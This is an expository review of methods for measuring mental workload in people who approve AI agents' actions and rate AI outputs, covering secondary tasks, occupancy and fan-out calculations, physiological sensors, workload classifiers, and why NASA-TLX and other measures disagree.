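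One objection is that the extra task interferes with her work. At an average of one signal every four seconds, she would press the button about 900 times an hour. She might tolerate that in a half-hour session to compare two approval screens, but not in her daily work.

The reviewer can also favor one task over the other. If the buzzing signal annoys her, she may answer it promptly and skim the code, and her quick responses will look like low load. Experimenters normally tell people to put the main task first, but they need to check that people did. If a group of reviewers catches as many seeded bad changes with the signals as without them, their response times are easier to believe.

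A secondary task also measures some capacities better than others. In Wickens's account of divided resources, a vibration competes with reading for perception and thought but not for the eyes. A cluttered screen could therefore strain the reviewer's vision without much slowing her response to the vibration. Her responses to a flashing light would show more of that strain, but the light would also interfere more with her reading. White's study used signals on the skin, so it may have missed any extra visual demand that the AI assistant placed on developers.

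In some tasks, spare capacity has little to do with good judgment. Vogl and colleagues explain a distinction that Norman and Bobrow drew in 1975 between tasks limited by a person's resources and tasks limited by the data. Reading a blurred letter on an eye chart is limited by the data. Trying harder doesn't make the letter clearer, and doing a second task at the same time makes reading it only a little harder. Approving a command is similar when the request doesn't show which files the command will delete. The overseer may have plenty of spare capacity and still decide badly, and sending her fewer requests wouldn't help.

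Capacity also varies from day to day. The Defense Intelligence Agency suggests giving people a reference task before and after the main work to account for this and to detect fatigue. Two minutes of the detection task alone, at 9 a.m. and again at 5 p.m., would probably show whether the reviewer's reactions had slowed.

Spare capacity is a design requirement for spacecraft. NASA's *Cognitive Workload Assessment Methods* (2023) tells designers to change a task if a simulation shows that it leaves the crew little or no capacity to handle a concurrent problem. However, the limit is based on crew members' own ratings, which may go no higher than 3 on the ten-level Bedford scale for normal tasks and 6 for unusual ones.

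### Occupancy

Time is the easiest thing to measure, because most review software already records it. Occupancy is the time the work requires divided by the time available. Forty approvals an hour at 45 seconds each take 1,800 of the 3,600 seconds, so occupancy is 50%. At 90 seconds each, occupancy is 100%.

The Defense Intelligence Agency calls this utilisation, and reports that in control and supervisory tasks performance generally begins to decline at around 70%. For someone with 40 approvals an hour, that is 63 seconds each. The figure is a rule of thumb from other jobs, but there is a good reason to expect trouble well short of 100%, which is that requests don't arrive evenly. In the simplest model of a queue, with random arrivals and variable handling times, the average wait before the overseer gets to a request is

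handling time × occupancy / (1 − occupancy)

If approvals take 45 seconds on average, the wait is 45 seconds at 50% occupancy, 105 seconds at 70% and nearly seven minutes at 90%. An overseer at 90% occupancy has a queue most of the time, made up of agents that can't proceed without her approval.

Occupancy is a poor guide to how hard the work is. An hour with 40 trivial approvals and an hour with 40 difficult ones have the same occupancy if each approval takes 45 seconds. The calculation also treats watching and waiting as free time, even if the overseer is trying to remember what six agents were doing.

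Teams can easily get the required time wrong, too. Suppose the number of requests doubles to 80 an hour and the overseer halves her time on each to 22.5 seconds. Occupancy calculated from the logs will still be 50%. If each request needs 45 seconds, the true occupancy is 100%, and she is keeping up by skipping half of the work. The team should therefore measure the required time from careful reviews done without a queue, and measure it again when the requests change.

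### How many agents can one person supervise?

Researchers who study people in charge of several robots turn the calculation around and ask how many robots one person can run. They call the answer fan-out:

fan-out = (time an agent can be left alone / time each intervention takes) + 1

If an agent can work alone for twelve minutes and each intervention takes three, fan-out, the number of agents one person can oversee, is 12 / 3 + 1 = 5. The overseer has time to deal with four other agents before the first needs attention again.

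If each agent needs three minutes of intervention in every fifteen, an overseer running five agents spends all her time on interventions. Her fan-out is five, because fan-out is the number of agents at which occupancy, the share of her time spent on interventions, reaches 100%. Four agents would take up 80% of her time and three would take up 60%, so she can run at most three if she wants to stay below 70%.

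The basic formula also assumes that she can switch instantly and that no agent ever waits. If she takes a minute to recall what each agent was doing, each intervention takes four minutes, and fan-out falls to 12 / 4 + 1 = 4. Drone researchers also add the time a vehicle waits because the operator is busy with another or hasn't noticed that it needs attention. Adding two minutes of waiting lowers fan-out to 12 / 6 + 1 = 3. Whether to count waiting depends on how much harm the delay does. A drone may lose its target in two minutes, while a paused coding agent usually just finishes later.

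The hardest number to obtain is how long an agent can be left alone. It depends on how much damage the organisation is willing to risk before someone checks on the agent. The average time between an agent's requests for help can overstate it, because an agent that asks for help after twelve minutes may have gone wrong after two.

The Defense Intelligence Agency gives limits of 16 craft when the operator only chooses destinations, 7 for moderately complex piloting or missions, and 4 when the craft are complex and differ from one another. These limits may not carry over to coding agents, but they fall in the order the formula would predict, assuming complex craft need more and longer interventions.

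### What does a quick decision mean?

If the reviewer approves a change in eight seconds, the change may have been a corrected spelling mistake, she may know the module so well that eight seconds was enough, or she may not have read it.

Donnelly, Muhl-Richardson and colleagues (2019), in *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*, report that when targets are rare in a visual search, people are quicker to say that nothing is there and look at fewer objects before they say so. An overseer whose agent is nearly always right also rarely has an error to find, so her approvals might speed up for the same reason, even if her load is low.

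Slow decisions aren't necessarily careful either. Hettiachchi and colleagues split their photographs into smaller jobs of up to three faces. The average task time rose from about three minutes to nine or ten, but accuracy didn't improve. With visible gold, workers were both faster and more accurate than at the start. The researchers timed each task from acceptance to submission, so some of that time may have been spent away from the screen. Review software that records how long a page was open has the same flaw.

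Forcing people to slow down doesn't seem to help much. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven ways Wolfe and colleagues tried to reduce misses of rare targets, including slowing people's responses. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback improved detection, and these also increased false alarms. A minimum reading time on an approval screen may therefore slow decisions without changing them.

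To find out what an eight-second approval means, we need the other two measures. If reviewers worked with both seeded items and a detection task for a while, these are the patterns to expect when approvals are quick:

| Reason for quick approvals | Seeded bad items | Responses to signals |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The changes are easy | Most caught | Fast |
| The reviewer is skilled | Most caught | Fast |
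| The reviewer isn't reading | Many missed | Fast |
| The reviewer is overloaded and rushing | Many missed | Slow |

A reviewer who isn't reading has plenty of spare capacity, so without planted errors she would look just like an expert. To tell whether the changes are easy or the reviewer is skilled, a manager can give the same changes to several people. If everyone approves them in eight seconds and still catches the planted errors, the changes were easy.

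## What do eyes, heart and brain signals reveal about load?

Sensors can monitor a reviewer all morning without her having to answer questions or do an extra task. They measure load indirectly, through changes in the eyes, heart, skin or brain that often accompany mental effort but also have other causes.

*A Systematic Review of Physiological Measures of Mental Workload* covers 91 studies. Heart measures had a significant association with load 76% of the time, brain-wave measures 73% and eye measures 67%. These percentages show how often an association was found, not how strong it was, and researchers tend to publish positive results more readily. *Combining and comparing EEG, peripheral physiology and eye-related measures* reports no obvious "winning" measure. One earlier review suggested that heart-rate variability was the most reliable, while another covered 19 studies that hadn't recorded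 it.

### Eyes

The pupil widens with mental effort, as in Kahneman's reward experiment, because the nerves that prepare the body for action also act on the muscles of the iris. An eye tracker, usually an infrared camera under the screen, records the pupil's width many times a second. The main problem is brightness, which can change the width by several millimetres, while mental effort usually changes it by less than half a millimetre. If our reviewer switches from a dark code editor to a white documentation page, her pupils will narrow even if the documentation is harder to understand.

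Eye trackers also record blinks and fixations, the short pauses in which the eyes rest on one spot. *Using Biometrics to Understand AI-Assisted Coding Performance and its Perception* (Burelli, Calefato and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier work on both. People reading from a screen blink less as the material gets harder, apparently to avoid interrupting what they see. In listening and physical tasks, people blink more under load, so the blink rate of a reviewer who reads code during a phone call is hard to interpret. Fixations tend to get longer when something is hard to process. But long or unfamiliar words also lengthen them, so a comparison of two review screens should use the same code on both.

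### Heart and skin

Heart rate generally rises with load, and the gaps between beats become more even. At rest, the gaps vary because a nerve that slows the heart acts partly in rhythm with breathing. The nerve's influence weakens during effort. RMSSD, a common measure of this variability, is the square root of the average squared change from one gap to the next.

Suppose the gaps between our reviewer's heartbeats are 800, 850, 790 and 840 milliseconds while she rests. They change by 50, 60 and 50, so her RMSSD is about 54 milliseconds. If the gaps during a hard review are 760, 775, 765 and 780, it is about 14. (A real measurement needs many more beats.)

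*Mental Workload Estimation Based on Physiological Features for Pilot-UAV Teaming Applications* reports that heart rate rose and heart rate variability fell in 14 people when a piloting task with drones got harder. In *Multisubject "Learning" for Mental Workload Classification*, people did a memory task in which they compared each item with the one two or three places earlier. Their heart and breathing measures differed from those in a version with almost no memory load, but the paper reports no difference between the two-place and three-place versions. Heart measures may therefore show that someone is working hard but not how close they are to their limit.

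Stress, speech and posture all affect the heart. Talking changes a person's breathing, which changes heart-rate variability, and standing up raises the heart rate. Longo and colleagues warn that physical load has to stay roughly constant during measurement. Fixed heart-rate thresholds don't work for desk work. *Systematic review of neurophysiological assessment techniques and metrics for mental workload evaluation* describes a scale developed with 28 industrial workers, in which 70 to 100 beats a minute means low workload and 100 to 125 means moderate workload. Because that scale includes physical work, a seated code reviewer would seldom reach "moderate", however hard the code was.

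Many wristbands also measure how well the skin conducts electricity, which depends on sweat. Researchers separate the slowly changing level from responses that last a few seconds. Stress and surprise cause these responses too, and a warm room makes people sweat whatever they are doing.

### Brain

Electroencephalography (EEG) uses electrodes on the scalp to record voltages from large groups of brain cells. Software splits the signal into frequency bands and calculates the strength, or power, of each. As load rises, theta power (4 to 8 cycles a second) usually increases over the front of the head, and alpha power (8 to 12) usually decreases nearer the back. Some researchers divide theta power by alpha power to get a single number that rises with load.

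*EEG measures of cognitive workload*, a meta-analysis of 24 studies with 723 participants, found that load raised theta power by 0.68 standard deviations, with a margin of error from 0.41 to 0.95, and lowered alpha power by only 0.25. If readings follow normal curves with equal spread, a theta reading under high load would exceed one under low load about 68% of the time, so a single reading is weak evidence of load.

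Drowsiness makes theta especially hard to interpret in a long shift. *Let Complexity Bring Clarity* reports that theta power also rises with fatigue, sleepiness and surprise. If our reviewer's theta rises at half past four, she may have opened a difficult change or be falling asleep. Alpha could help distinguish the two because it tends to rise when people relax, but its link with load is weaker.

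Muscle activity also interferes with EEG readings, since a frown or a clenched jaw can produce a larger voltage than the brain does. Wong, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Region-Level EEG Contributions to Cognitive Workload Prediction*, found that models using only electrodes at the front of the head tended to outperform models using the whole scalp. This favors using a simple headband, but blinks and frowns interfere most at the forehead.

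Near-infrared measurement shines light through the forehead, and detectors a few centimetres away measure how much comes back. Active parts of the brain receive extra oxygen-rich blood, which absorbs the light differently from oxygen-poor blood. Burelli and colleagues describe two studies of programmers that found more activity in the frontal cortex when code was more complex or when people had to memorise variables. The blood takes several seconds to respond, so the method suits a long review better than an eight-second approval. Kingphai and Moshfeghi, in *Mental Workload Assessment Using Deep Learning Models from EEG Signals*, describe it as portable and fairly cheap, but easily disturbed by movement and by other changes in blood flow.

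### The same person at different times

All these signals track changes within one person better than they rank people. If our reviewer's pulse rises from 58 to 66 during a hard change and her colleague's rises from 75 to 78, the colleague still has the higher pulse, although it rose less.

*Effects of Mental Workload Manipulation on Electroencephalography Spectrum Oscillation and Microstates* reports that theta power in the EEG rose by only 0.20 standard deviations when people's load was high, but the rise was statistically significant (p < 0.001). This could happen if theta rose a little in most people while their usual levels differed widely. To account for such differences, researchers often rescale each person's readings against that person's own average or a resting period. If a manager compares raw readings from two reviewers, the gap may reflect physical differences between them more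 than differences in their workload.

### Training a classifier

Each signal alone is a weak measure of load, so many researchers train a machine-learning classifier to combine them. People wear sensors during easy and hard tasks. Software cuts the recordings into short windows and calculates features of each, such as theta power or average heart rate. The researchers label every window, and the classifier learns which features go with which label.

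The labels used to train classifiers often come from questionnaires. Wong and colleagues divided NASA-TLX scores into low, medium and high thirds and used these as labels. A classifier trained this way learns to predict people's own ratings, including any mistakes in them, so it can't be used to check whether those ratings are right.

The way researchers test a classifier can affect its measured accuracy more than the choice of sensors. Many shuffle all the windows of recorded signal together, train on most of them and test on the rest. But neighbouring windows from one person are nearly alike, and overlapping windows share some of the same data, so a classifier can score well by recognising the person and the moment without detecting load. Kingphai and Moshfeghi, who reviewed 108 papers, warn that shuffling inflates accuracy. A stricter method is to train on everyone except one person, test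 on that person, and repeat for each participant.

*Why Nonlinear Models Matter* (Shahriar, 2025) used wristband data to distinguish a mentally demanding task from a baseline. The classifier was 98.5% accurate when tested on a held-out 20% of the data, but 49.9% accurate when tested on one unseen person at a time. Based on the published precision and recall, about 63% of the time windows in the first evaluation came from the demanding task. If the proportion was similar in the second, always guessing "demanding" would have been more accurate than the classifier. Shahriar says the first evaluation also tested only people who were not in the training data, which is hard to reconcile with the much lower accuracy in the second.

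Other recent results on unseen people are better, but they concern easier or different questions:

- *ErgoAssist* (2026) reports 90% accuracy with consumer EEG, but only for telling rest from activity. Our reviewer is active nearly all day.
- *Practical flow state detection* (2026) used an EEG headband to detect flow, or deep absorption in a task. Accuracy was 97% on randomly split data and at most 82.75% on unseen people.
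- *Synheart Capacity* (2026) used wearable signals from 21 people to classify stress and effort, and averaged 71%, where chance is 50%. For effort, it left out the labels from a condition with interruptions because their meaning was unclear. Interruptions are a large part of approving agents' actions.

One reason for the falls is that brain signals differ between people. *ProtoGIB-Workload* (2026) describes the pattern of connections between brain areas as an "individual signature". One person's patterns during two different tasks are often more alike than two people's patterns during the same task. Head shape and electrode position also affect the signals.

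Even the same person's signals change from day to day because of fatigue, stress or a headset that sits slightly differently. A new task is also a problem because it may use different parts of the brain. Kingphai and Moshfeghi describe an attempt to transfer a classifier from one task to another, which averaged only 30% accuracy, too low for practical use. A classifier trained on memory games might therefore not work for code review.

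Training on more varied data may help. *OmniEEG-Bench* (Lu, Li et al., 2026) compared ten large EEG models on 54 datasets and found that models trained on more datasets tended to do better. But most models fell close to chance with 60% or more of the electrode channels blanked out. Someone who fits a headset at home without help may well have several electrodes in poor contact.

### Programmers with and without AI

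Burelli and colleagues recorded most of these signals in one experiment, along with self-ratings and the quality of the work. The 60 participants were computer science students, 34 in Bari and 26 in Copenhagen. About half were undergraduates, and 82% used AI daily. Each student had 20 minutes for each of two small Java programs, one to choose a phone's network connection and one to run an online shop. They used ChatGPT for one program and no AI for the other, in varying order. The instructions were mostly diagrams, so that students couldn't simply paste them into the chat.

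All the students wore EEG sensors and sat in front of an eye tracker. Only those in Bari wore a wristband that measured heart rate and skin conductance, because no wristband was available in Copenhagen. Everyone filled in the NASA-TLX questionnaire after each task.

Nobody produced code that compiled and ran against the planned tests, and everyone used the full 20 minutes, so the researchers scored how much of each solution was correct and split the scores into high and low. They then related these scores to the signals from early, midway and late in the task.

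| Signal | Difference with AI | Link with performance, without AI | Link with performance, with AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Theta/alpha ratio | Lower, but not on the second task | None clear | None clear |
| Blink rate | Higher, on the second task only | More blinks midway, better work | More blinks midway, worse work |
| Skin conductance level | None | Higher level early and midway, better work | None at those times |
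| Size of skin responses | None | Larger responses early, worse work | None early |
| Heart-rate variability | None | None clear | None clear |

The researchers interpret the lower theta/alpha ratio and the extra blinks as signs that students engaged less when ChatGPT did part of the work. This is plausible, but the evidence is weak. Neither signal differed on both tasks, and the researchers had not preregistered blink rate as a measure. AI use and task order together explained only 2% of the variation in the ratio, and adding differences between individuals raised this to 24%. The direction is also the opposite of what White's slower responses suggested, although White's developers were reading code and these students were writing it. Undergraduates and graduates responded similarly.

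Neither self-rated mental demand, the NASA-TLX scale closest to load, nor the average of all six scales was clearly linked to performance. Students who reported more effort did worse, with or without AI. Those who reported more physical demand did worse only without AI, which is odd for desk work. Students who gave themselves higher performance scores did better, which the researchers take as evidence that the students judged themselves accurately. That holds only if a high score meant good performance on the researchers' form, since on the standard NASA-TLX it means poor performance.

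Two other studies recorded EEG while people worked with a language model. In an essay-writing experiment by Kosmyna and colleagues (2025), cited by Burelli and colleagues, people who used a model had weaker connections between brain areas than those who used a search engine or no tool. *Asking Questions the Right Way* (Sankar, Yadav and colleagues, 2026) tested a system that helps people write prompts. Average NASA-TLX scores fell from 39.6 to 21.7, but only four people took part. The paper describes the effect sizes as unstable and not generalisable, so its EEG data can't show much about load.

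### Remote raters and long shifts

A wristband is the only one of these sensors that most people could comfortably wear for eight hours, but climbing the stairs or talking to a colleague can easily distort its readings. A webcam can count blinks, but it has to film the rater's face at home. Pupil measurement needs steady lighting, which an employer can't control in raters' homes. Headsets need fitting and checking, and Burelli and colleagues recalibrated their sensors even between two 20-minute tasks.

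Accuracy is a bigger obstacle than comfort. The average accuracy in *Synheart Capacity* was 71%. Suppose a classifier is that accurate both when a reviewer is overloaded and when she isn't. If she is overloaded for 48 minutes of a 480-minute shift and the classifier judges every minute, it will correctly flag about 34 minutes and wrongly flag about 125, so nearly four in five alarms would be false. Training the classifier on her own data might help, but she would have to repeat easy and hard reference tasks, perhaps every day.

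The recordings can also indicate that someone is stressed or sleepy, which a rater may not want an employer to know. Removing names may not make EEG anonymous if the patterns are as individual as *ProtoGIB-Workload* suggests. Burelli and colleagues withheld video, screen recordings and biometric traces that might identify a student, to comply with their ethics approvals and the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law.

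For everyday monitoring of remote raters, these drawbacks outweigh what the signals can currently add. The signals are more useful in a short study with volunteers, such as one comparing two approval screens. Each volunteer can use both screens on the same day and in the same light, with the order varied between volunteers. This avoids most of the differences between people and days.

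## Why do workload measures disagree, and which can be trusted?

Suppose our reviewer tries a new approval screen. Her NASA-TLX score falls, she responds more slowly on the detection task, and her pulse stays the same. If load is a single quantity, at most one of these results can be right. Researchers call agreement between different measures of the same thing convergent validity, and workload measures often lack it.

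### Reliable measures that don't agree

*The Psychometrics of Mental Workload* (Matthews, Reinerman-Jones and colleagues, 2015) studied 150 people who operated a simulated unmanned ground vehicle. In four scenarios, they had to detect threats, changes on a map, or both at once. The researchers collected workload ratings and recorded EEG, heart signals, eye movements, oxygen levels at the front of the brain and the speed of blood flow to the brain.

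Several measures differed between the scenarios, and each was reliable. But the correlations between NASA-TLX ratings and sensor readings hardly exceeded chance, which seldom produces a correlation above about 0.16 with 150 people. A factor analysis, which looks for groups of measures that rise and fall together, found no general workload factor. Reinerman-Jones, Matthews and Barber (2014), in *Psychophysiological Metrics For Workload Are Demand-Sensitive But Multifactorial*, had already found several separate factors, each limited to one response system, such as the heart or the eyes. The 2015 analysis had one partial exception. When the researchers looked at how much each person changed between low and high load, heart-rate variability and oxygen at the front of the brain seemed to form a common factor, which they interpreted as effort.

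It may seem odd that two measures can both respond to a harder task and still be unrelated. Here is how four reviewers might react when they move from a one-file change to a nine-file change:

| Reviewer | Rise in workload rating | Rise in pulse (beats a minute) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | 10 | 2 |
| B | 10 | 8 |
| C | 30 | 2 |
| D | 30 | 8 |

On average, the rating rises by 20 points and the pulse by 5 beats, so either measure would show that the nine-file change is harder. But the two columns are uncorrelated. A manager relieving the most heavily loaded people would pick C and D by rating, but B and D by pulse. This is why Matthews and colleagues advise particular caution about individual operators.

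Measurement error weakens correlations, but probably not enough to explain why the correlations between workload measures are so low. The expected observed correlation is the true correlation multiplied by the square root of the product of the two measures' reliabilities. If both measures had a reliability of 0.8, a true correlation of 0.7 would still appear as 0.56.

The pattern of disagreement also changes from task to task. *What do subjective workload scales really measure?* (Matthews, De Winter and Hancock, 2019) discusses four simulation studies in which harder tasks always raised people's workload ratings but had inconsistent physical effects. Heart-rate variability, which is supposed to fall under load, sometimes rose. In one study, 81 people in a simulated nuclear control room rated detecting changes in gauges as the most demanding task. Their EEG suggested it was the least demanding,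 while their heart rate and blood flow suggested that checking the controls was harder.

Some studies find that ratings, sensors and secondary tasks agree. Matthews, De Winter and Hancock think the evidence for this may be stronger when researchers compare each person only with themselves.

### When ratings and performance part ways

Ratings can also conflict with performance. In the clearest cases, people perform better on the version of a task they rate as harder. Yeh (1986) calls this conflict "dissociation" in *The Dissociation of Subjective Measures of Mental Workload and Performance*.

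In *Dissociation of performance and subjective measures of workload*, Wickens and Yeh (1988) argue that the measures disagree because ratings and performance have different causes. Performance depends on how many mental resources people devote to their tasks, how efficiently they use them, and how much the tasks compete for the same ones. Ratings rise with the resources people devote and with the demands on working memory. If a bonus makes our reviewer try harder, she may catch more bad changes and also report a higher load. If a colleague starts typing messages to her instead of speaking, her reviews may suffer without much change in her rating.

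*Why Do Performance and Subjective Workload Measures Dissociate?* (Yeh and Wickens, 1984) describes three experiments that supported the theory. Ratings depended more on how many tasks people were doing at once and were less sensitive than performance to competition between tasks. This could explain why White's developers responded more slowly with an AI assistant but didn't rate their workload higher. It also suggests that ratings might exaggerate the load of watching six quiet agents and understate the load of reading two texts at once.

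When a task gets harder, some people also try harder to keep up their performance. Self-ratings can show this extra effort when a count of mistakes doesn't. But De Waard and Lewis-Evans (2014), in *Self-report scales alone cannot capture mental workload*, point out that people aren't aware of all the extra effort they make, so self-ratings can miss it too.

Others lower their goals, as our reviewer did when she checked only that the tests passed. People may also misjudge demands they choose themselves. In a driving simulator study that Matthews, De Winter and Hancock describe, drivers rated their effort lower when lanes were wider, even though they drove considerably faster.

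Workload ratings can also reflect how badly people think they did. In *Dissociations among measures of mental workload*, Casper had 18 people judge the lengths of lines and gave them false feedback that they had met their goal or fallen short by 7% or 14%. The worse the feedback, the higher they rated their workload, but the other measures didn't show this pattern. A reviewer who has just learned that she approved a bad change may therefore rate an ordinary morning's work as hard. It is safer to collect ratings before giving people their results.

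A single rating is compatible with several of these explanations. De Winter (2014), in *Controversy in human factors constructs and the explosive use of the NASA-TLX*, reproduces a matrix by Hancock that combines changes in workload with changes in performance. Applied to code review, it looks roughly like this:

| | Catches more bad changes | Catches as many | Catches fewer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
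| Rating rises | Extra effort is paying off | Extra effort is keeping performance steady | The work has become harder |
| Rating stays the same | She hasn't noticed that she is doing better | Nothing has changed | She hasn't noticed that she is doing worse |
| Rating falls | The work has become easier | She has become more skilled | She has given up |

Dissociation is common even in tasks that need a lot of attention. Matthews, De Winter and Hancock list ten correlations between NASA-TLX scores and performance, from studies by Matthews with 101 to 342 people each. People who reported a higher workload did significantly worse on only four of the ten measures. The strongest correlation was −0.35, which accounts for about 12% of the variation in performance. The correlation with drivers' speed in responding to hazards was 0.02. People's answers to the separate question about their own performance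 were clearly linked to their actual performance on seven of the ten measures.

### How researchers use NASA-TLX

Some of the disagreement between studies may come from how researchers use the questionnaire. Babaei and colleagues searched the proceedings of the CHI conference from 1981 to 2020 and found 311 full papers whose authors had measured mental workload. Of these, 270 appeared after 2010, and all but two of the 270 used NASA-TLX. The researchers examined a random sample of 75 in detail and set one aside because it gave no details of its NASA-TLX results. In the rest, they found:

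- 22 different terms for what the questionnaire measured, including "difficulty" and "cognitive load", and five papers with no term at all
- 16 papers that stated whether the scores were weighted (14 raw, two weighted)
- five that mentioned whether people answered on paper, on a computer or in some other way
- 14 with modified scales, for instance with seven or ten points
- five with added scales, such as satisfaction or annoyance
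- 20 that compared the scales separately without calculating an overall score
- six that used only some of the scales to compare workload, and two that used only mental demand

These counts are rough because the sample has a margin of error of ten percentage points. Babaei and colleagues object to using only some of the scales, but in their own data the six scales overlapped so much that a subset could give the same results. Not reporting the scoring method is worse, because when two such studies disagree, readers can't tell whether people's workload differed or only the scoring method did.

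### Two questionnaires on the same task

Babaei and colleagues also tested whether NASA-TLX agrees with a newer questionnaire, the Multiple Resources Questionnaire (MRQ), which builds on Wickens's idea of divided resources. Respondents rate, from 0 (no usage) to 4 (extreme usage), how heavily a task used each of 17 capacities, such as short-term memory, recognising words or moving the hands.

The researchers analysed data from 98 people who typed sentences online using only the space bar. Groups of letters lit up in turn, and people pressed the bar when the group containing the letter they needed was lit. They then chose the word from a list in the same way. Each step lasted one second for one group of participants and half a second for the other. Everyone did the typing task twice, once after an easy memory task and once after a hard one. Each time, they filled in both questionnaires about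 the typing alone.

The overall NASA-TLX and MRQ scores had a rank correlation of only 0.23. In a factor analysis, the NASA-TLX scales all belonged to one factor and the MRQ scales to the other four. Neither score differed significantly between the two typing speeds. The average raw NASA-TLX score was 48 in the faster version, which the researchers considered harder, and 52 in the slower one. The MRQ averages were 1.56 and 1.42. People who reported a higher workload typed slightly more slowly, with correlations of −0.23 for NASA-TLX and −0.16 for the MRQ.

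The results were better in two respects. Answers within each questionnaire were reasonably consistent with one another, and the memory task had no significant effect on ratings of the typing that followed. The average NASA-TLX scores were 49.9 after the easy memory task and 50.6 after the hard one. But a questionnaire that is insensitive to most differences in workload would also show no effect.

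Babaei and colleagues conclude that the two questionnaires probably measure different things, and that researchers shouldn't use either to predict performance. They also suggest that the questionnaires may be too insensitive to detect differences in difficulty. However, the faster version of the task, which was meant to be harder, may not have been much harder, and this weakens the evidence for insensitivity. People in the faster version needed an average of 11.81 steps per character, against 5.64 in the slower one, but each step took half as long. They therefore spent about 5.9 seconds per character, against 5.6 in the slower version, or roughly two words a minute in both. Each person also tried only one speed, so nobody could compare the two, a weakness the researchers acknowledge.

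Neither problem accounts for the low correlation between the questionnaires. But several MRQ questions, such as those about recognising faces or feeling shapes, had little to do with typing, so some disagreement was likely. Matthews, De Winter and Hancock report that other comparisons of workload questionnaires have found much stronger agreement. Results from one typing task can't establish how well the questionnaires would agree for code review.

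### Is workload a real quantity?

Researchers disagree about what these failures mean. If workload is a real quantity that, like creativity, can't be observed directly, it should show itself in several ways, and good measures of it should agree. But "workload" may be only a convenient summary. Babaei and colleagues give the example of hunger, which can be shorthand for the relationship between how long people go without food and how they then eat. In that case, a NASA-TLX score describes people's answers on a form, and there is no reason to expect it to match their pupil width.

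Dekker and Hollnagel (2004), in *Human factors and folk models*, make the more basic criticism that human factors researchers often rely on folk models, which replace one label with another instead of breaking a problem into measurable parts. They also argue that nobody can prove such models wrong, and that people apply them to situations they were never meant for. Their main example is complacency about automation, but the criticism is easy to apply to load. For example, someone might say a reviewer missed a bad change because she was overloaded, when the only evidence that she was overloaded is that she missed the change.

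Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens replied in 2008 that workload "is not a statement of fact" (quoted in de Winter), so it makes no sense to ask whether the concept itself is false. They defended it as something researchers can quantify and use to make predictions, and they pointed to a large body of experiments. This is a fair answer about the concept, but particular claims about load still have to be testable. For example, "Reviewers miss more bad changes when their load is high" is testable if the researcher measures load by something other than the missed changes.

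De Winter largely sides with Parasuraman and his colleagues. He compares workload to quality of life, which may not correspond to any single real thing, although a questionnaire about it might help predict suicide risk. On this view, a workload score is just the result of a procedure, and the procedure is good if it predicts something useful.

That makes the choice of questionnaire important, and de Winter doubts that researchers chose NASA-TLX on merit. He counted Google Scholar results for 22 workload questionnaires. From 1985 to 1988, 100 documents mentioned SWAT, the method with 27 cards, and 49 mentioned NASA-TLX. From 2009 to 2012, 219 mentioned SWAT and 2,966 mentioned NASA-TLX. He attributes this to the Matthew effect, in which popular things become more popular, and points out that known faults in NASA-TLX had gone uncorrected since 1986. The counts can't show why researchers chose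 it, though, and filling in NASA-TLX is also much quicker than sorting 27 cards.

The data don't fit well with the idea that workload measures all reflect a single hidden quantity. In the vehicle simulation, reliable measures shared no general factor, and across studies heart-rate variability didn't move consistently in one direction. People's bodies may react differently, with one person's load showing in the heart and another's in the brain, so comparisons between people could hide agreement within each person. But a common factor would still have to appear fairly consistently across different tasks, and so far it hasn't.

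If workload is only a summary of what each scale measures, we should expect the scales to disagree. Each scale should then be judged by how well it predicts performance, and NASA-TLX scores predicted performance on only four of the ten measures. This view also doesn't explain why making a task harder tends to change people's ratings, eye movements and brain signals at the same time.

The evidence best fits the view that workload measures track several real quantities, which tend to rise together when work gets harder but vary separately from person to person. Matthews, De Winter and Hancock suggest that ratings mainly reflect how people judge their own state in relation to their goals. In three studies, people who reported a higher workload also felt more threatened by the task (correlations of 0.30 to 0.45) and less in control of it (−0.29 to −0.37), though some of this correlation may arise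 because people answered all the questions themselves. In two of the three studies, workload ratings were unrelated to performance. In the vehicle simulation, ratings and sensor readings together explained 40% of the variation in how accurately people detected changes, and the sensors explained some variation that the ratings did not.

If load means how much of a person's capacity the work takes up, a detection task comes closest to measuring it. A self-rating measures how demanding the work felt, which matters for people's well-being even when it doesn't predict their mistakes.

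### What a study of overseers can conclude

One measure is enough for a narrow conclusion about the thing it measures. Explaining why overseers make mistakes takes several.

| Conclusion | Evidence needed |
| --- | --- |
| Reviewers find the new screen less demanding | Ratings of both screens from the same reviewers |
| Reviewers miss more bad changes in busy hours | Seeded items |
| The new screen leaves reviewers more spare capacity | Responses to a detection task, and seeded items to check that they didn't neglect the reviews |
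| Reviewers are coping well with extra work | Seeded items, and ratings or a detection task to check how hard they are straining |
| Reviewers miss bad changes because they are overloaded | Seeded items and a detection task, while the team deliberately varies the amount of work |
| One reviewer is closer to overload than another | Probably beyond current measures |

The first conclusion depends on having the same reviewers rate both screens. De Waard and Lewis-Evans argue that ratings alone only allow comparisons within the same person, because the scales have no absolute reference point. They recommend collecting ratings, performance and, if possible, physiological signals. They don't expect the three to correlate; if they always did, one measure would be enough.

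A team therefore shouldn't average its measures into a single load index. Suppose that with the new screen, workload ratings fall by half a standard deviation and missed changes rise by the same amount. The average shows no change, but reviewers now find the work easier and do it worse. That combination could mean they have stopped reading carefully, and the team would see the pattern only by reporting the two results separately.

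The more measures a team reports, the more likely it is that at least one will change by chance. If a team tests five unrelated measures and accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm on each, the risk of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. The team should therefore decide before the study which measure will answer its main question, and report the others whatever the results.

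## How has load been measured in people who rate AI outputs?

Researchers have recorded how preference annotators read and given NASA-TLX to a few small groups of raters. They have seldom measured load and accuracy in the same people. Recent preprints do not seem to include an experiment that varied the difficulty of RLHF raters' work and measured the effect on their load and choices, although one may exist in another field or inside a company.

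### What should make rating hard

Besides reading the responses and choosing between them, a preference annotator has to apply a set of guidelines. Several features of the job should affect load:

- Length. Longer responses take more reading and leave more to remember.
- Number of responses. Two responses make one pair to compare, and four make six, though a rater can skip some pairs when the order is obvious.
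- Specialist content. Someone who knows little about medicine has to look up a claim about drug doses or guess.
- Rating scale. A finer scale has more boundaries to remember. *Intuitionistic Fuzzy Sets for Large Language Model Data Annotation* (2025) reports that annotators worked 15.7% faster with a new kind of scale than with a plain choice between two responses. But each method had only five annotators, so the difference could come from the people.
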